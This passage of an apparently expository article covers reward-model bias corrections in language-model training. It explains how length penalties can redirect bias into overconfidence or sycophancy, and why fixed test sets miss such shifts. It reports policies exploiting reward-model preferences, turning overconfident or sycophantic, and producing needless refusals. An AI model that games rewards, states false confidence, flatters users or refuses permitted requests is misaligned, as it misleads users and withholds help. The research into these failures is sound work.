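$$\text{shift in } C = t\,(b + a\rho_C), \qquad \text{shift in } Q = t\,(w + a\rho_Q).$$

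Both shifts contain $a$, the reward for length, so removing that reward changes confidence by $-t\,a\rho_C$ and quality by $-t\,a\rho_Q$, even though the rewards for confidence and quality stay the same.

The table uses invented numbers, with $t = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $w = 1$. Longer answers are less confident ($\rho_C = -0.5$) and somewhat better ($\rho_Q = 0.3$).

| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Length rewarded ($a = 1$) | Reward removed ($a = 0$) | Length penalised ($a = -1$) |
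|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.05 | +0.05 | −0.95 |
| Confidence | 0 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| Quality | +1.30 | +1.00 | +0.70 |

At first the policy is no more confident than before training, because the reward for length lowers its confidence exactly as much as the reward for confidence raises it. A test for overconfidence at this stage would find none. The policy becomes overconfident only after someone removes the reward for length.

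Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another. The metaphor can mislead, because reducing the pressure on one feature need not increase it on another. If longer answers were also more confident, removing the reward for length would make the policy less confident too. The direction of the side effect depends on both the reward model and how features correlate across the base policy's answers.

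Features other than confidence can also change under a length penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Miao and colleagues, who trained three larger models with the same kind of penalty. Quality still declined late in training, and the fault they found in the answers was excessive caution, with needless refusals. They showed the caution through examples and did not measure whether policies trained without the penalty refused less.

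The explanation is also an inference for the 3-billion-parameter model, because Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether their reward model gave the policy's more confident answers higher scores at the same length. They expect that it did, mainly because of experiments on other reward models.

### Higher scores for confident answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct of these experiments in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers from the original RewardBench test suite and made two copies of each answer, adding a line that stated a confidence score on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy had a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a random score from 0 to 3. An ordinary reward model and a DPO model, scored by its implicit reward, both consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, whether the test suite marked the underlying answer as the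 better or the worse of its pair.

The two copies differed only in the stated number, so this is unusually clean evidence of a systematic error. The models tested shared this error. A third reward model, which Leng and colleagues used for training, also preferred confident versions of bad answers. The error probably comes from the raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that raters in preference datasets are biased against expressions of uncertainty.

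Leng and colleagues also asked two public models for their confidence before and after preference training. The scores were spread across the scale before training and clustered near the top afterwards. Lamparth and colleagues saw no such rise without a length penalty, possibly because their training was short and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The two effects could also have cancelled each other out, as in the invented example.

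A model should sound confident when it is right, so penalising all confidence would be a poor remedy. Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model on copies of answers with high and low confidence scores, so that it preferred high confidence on the better answer of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward model reduced calibration error on school maths by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

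Their other method leaves the reward model as it is. It removes the confidence statement from the answer, scores what is left as $\hat r$, and adjusts the result:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence costs a point. Below the average, the signs reverse. This also improved calibration, but it relies on the reward model to judge which answers are good. If the reward model overrates a persuasive wrong answer, the adjustment rewards the policy for being sure of it.

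Developers can avoid that problem where a program can check the answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths problems. Rewarding only correct answers left the model overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score left it well calibrated. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average by saying 60% and 0.33 by saying 90%, so it scores best by stating its actual accuracy. Other models and datasets showed a similar pattern, with one exception that the paper attributes to badly formatted answers.

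### Why a fixed test set can't show where a bias went

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. They confirm that the reward no longer correlates with length and that the reward model still picks the better answer about as often as before. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't tell from such checks whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or thrown away useful information.

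Their proof constructs four situations with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different base policies. The reward is $L + C + Q$, and the correction subtracts $L$. On the test set the three features are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. But its effect on an optimised policy depends on how the features are related in that policy's own answers. The table applies the formulas above at $t = 1$. It reverses the sign of one correlation in the original proof so that confidence rises instead of falling.

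| Base policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more overconfident |
| 3 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias moved, and worse answers |
| 4 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Useful information lost |

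Every score calculated from the test set, including accuracy, win rates and the correlation with any feature, is identical in the four cases because the test set is the same. Neither adding more features to the test set nor knowing the true quality of every answer in it would help tell the cases apart.

The proof depends on the test answers differing from what the base policy would write. If they come from the base policy, a developer can reweight them by $e^{t\,r}$, as in the formula for the ideal policy, to estimate what optimisation would do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception but add that the estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours answers that the base policy rarely gives, which is also when overoptimisation is most likely.

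A correction can also shrink the differences between scores without changing how the reward model ranks answers. If it halves the difference between every pair of scores, the model's accuracy stays the same, but the policy trains as if the optimisation strength $t$ had been halved. A developer might then credit the correction with an improvement that came only from weaker optimisation.

The theorem shows that test scores can mislead, but not how often they do. In practice, the scores carry some information. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results from best-of-n and 0.61 with those from PPO. Models with similar accuracy could still produce substantially different policies.

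Measuring the optimised policies directly solves the problem, but only for the features the developer measures. The developer trains one policy with the correction and one without, then compares the quality of their answers and the average level of each unwanted feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to distinguish the outcomes. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by these differences. In practice, it is hard to find a trustworthy measure of quality and decide which features to watch. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two or more unrelated base policies.

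The paper's definitions are also stricter than a developer may want, because they count any change in an unwanted feature as a redirection, even a reduction. In the original version of the second case, the correction improves quality and makes the policy less overconfident, but the paper still labels this a "contaminated success".

### Published length corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published ways of removing a preference for length. The first, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length, treats the prediction as bias and subtracts it. This assumes that an answer's true quality is unrelated to its length. The second, from Fein and colleagues, removes the component for length from the reward model's internal activity.

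A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each selected the answer it scored highest, before and after the correction. On general requests, the curve-fitting method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all answers were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

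Differences between prompts can produce this result. Suppose answers to a simple question average 100 tokens and a score of 1, answers to a complex one average 300 tokens and a score of 3, and length doesn't affect the score among answers to the same question. The fitted curve still rises by about one point per 100 tokens. Subtracting it removes the overall correlation, but it also penalises the longer of two answers to the same question by about a point for every extra 100 tokens. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so this new bias makes it favour shorter ones.

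The table gives results on general requests. The win rates come from an automated comparison that adjusts for length, and a win rate of 50% means the correction made no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation with length, before | Correlation after curve fitting | Win rate, curve fitting | Win rate, Fein and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
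| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After curve fitting, all four recent reward models penalised length on general requests. On school maths, the same method made all five models favour longer answers. The share of correct solutions picked by Allen AI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

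Allen AI's model is also the best example of why a low correlation with length isn't enough. Fein and colleagues' method brought the model's correlation almost to zero (−0.011), but the resulting win rate was the lowest in the table. The model had only slightly penalised length to begin with, so the correction may have removed something useful along with the bias. Nobody measured other features of the selected answers, so the cause is unknown.

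The differences under curve fitting are small, at most 1.8 percentage points from an even result. The comparison is also not neutral, because Lamparth and Fein helped develop the other method. They used the curve-fitting method at a standard setting without tuning it for each reward model, as its developers had done. The method did better in its original tests. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, it raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models, and policies trained on the corrected rewards had length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 percentage points higher.

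Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers that propose or test corrections to reward models or preference training. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the retest. Twelve reported better answers but did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers, and none of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

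The survey shows that evidence is missing, not that the methods fail. Some of the twelve may well have removed a bias without side effects. One of the papers, by Bu and colleagues, suggests that correcting too strongly is part of the problem. After they balanced the training comparisons by length, the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before preference training, and the policy lost 45% of comparisons and won 25%. With their own method, which learns how much length should count for each prompt, answers averaged 228 tokens, and the policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%.

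### Shorter answers that take the user's side

A length penalty could also affect sycophancy, because length and sycophancy are related in language models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues measured this relationship in data from the Stanford study published in Science. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit stories whose writers most commenters had blamed. A language model had labelled 38.7% of the answers as endorsing what the writer did.

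Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjusting for the model and the story. An answer that disagrees may need more room to give reasons and describe the other person's side. The Stanford researchers did find that sycophantic answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

If the same relationship holds when a policy is trained, penalising length would favour answers that take the user's side. The evidence for this is limited, because the difference is only a correlation and depends on how one measures sycophancy. Each model also gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the writer was at fault. Models that cleared the writer gave answers only 15 characters shorter, a difference that could be due to chance.

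The earlier finding, by contrast, suggests that a length penalty might reduce sycophancy, because a policy that exploited a preference for length also became more sycophantic. In the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, the penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy. That test covered only factual answers that the user questioned, and the model already gave up 65% of its correct answers before training. The test did not measure whether the shorter answers took the user's side in personal disputes.
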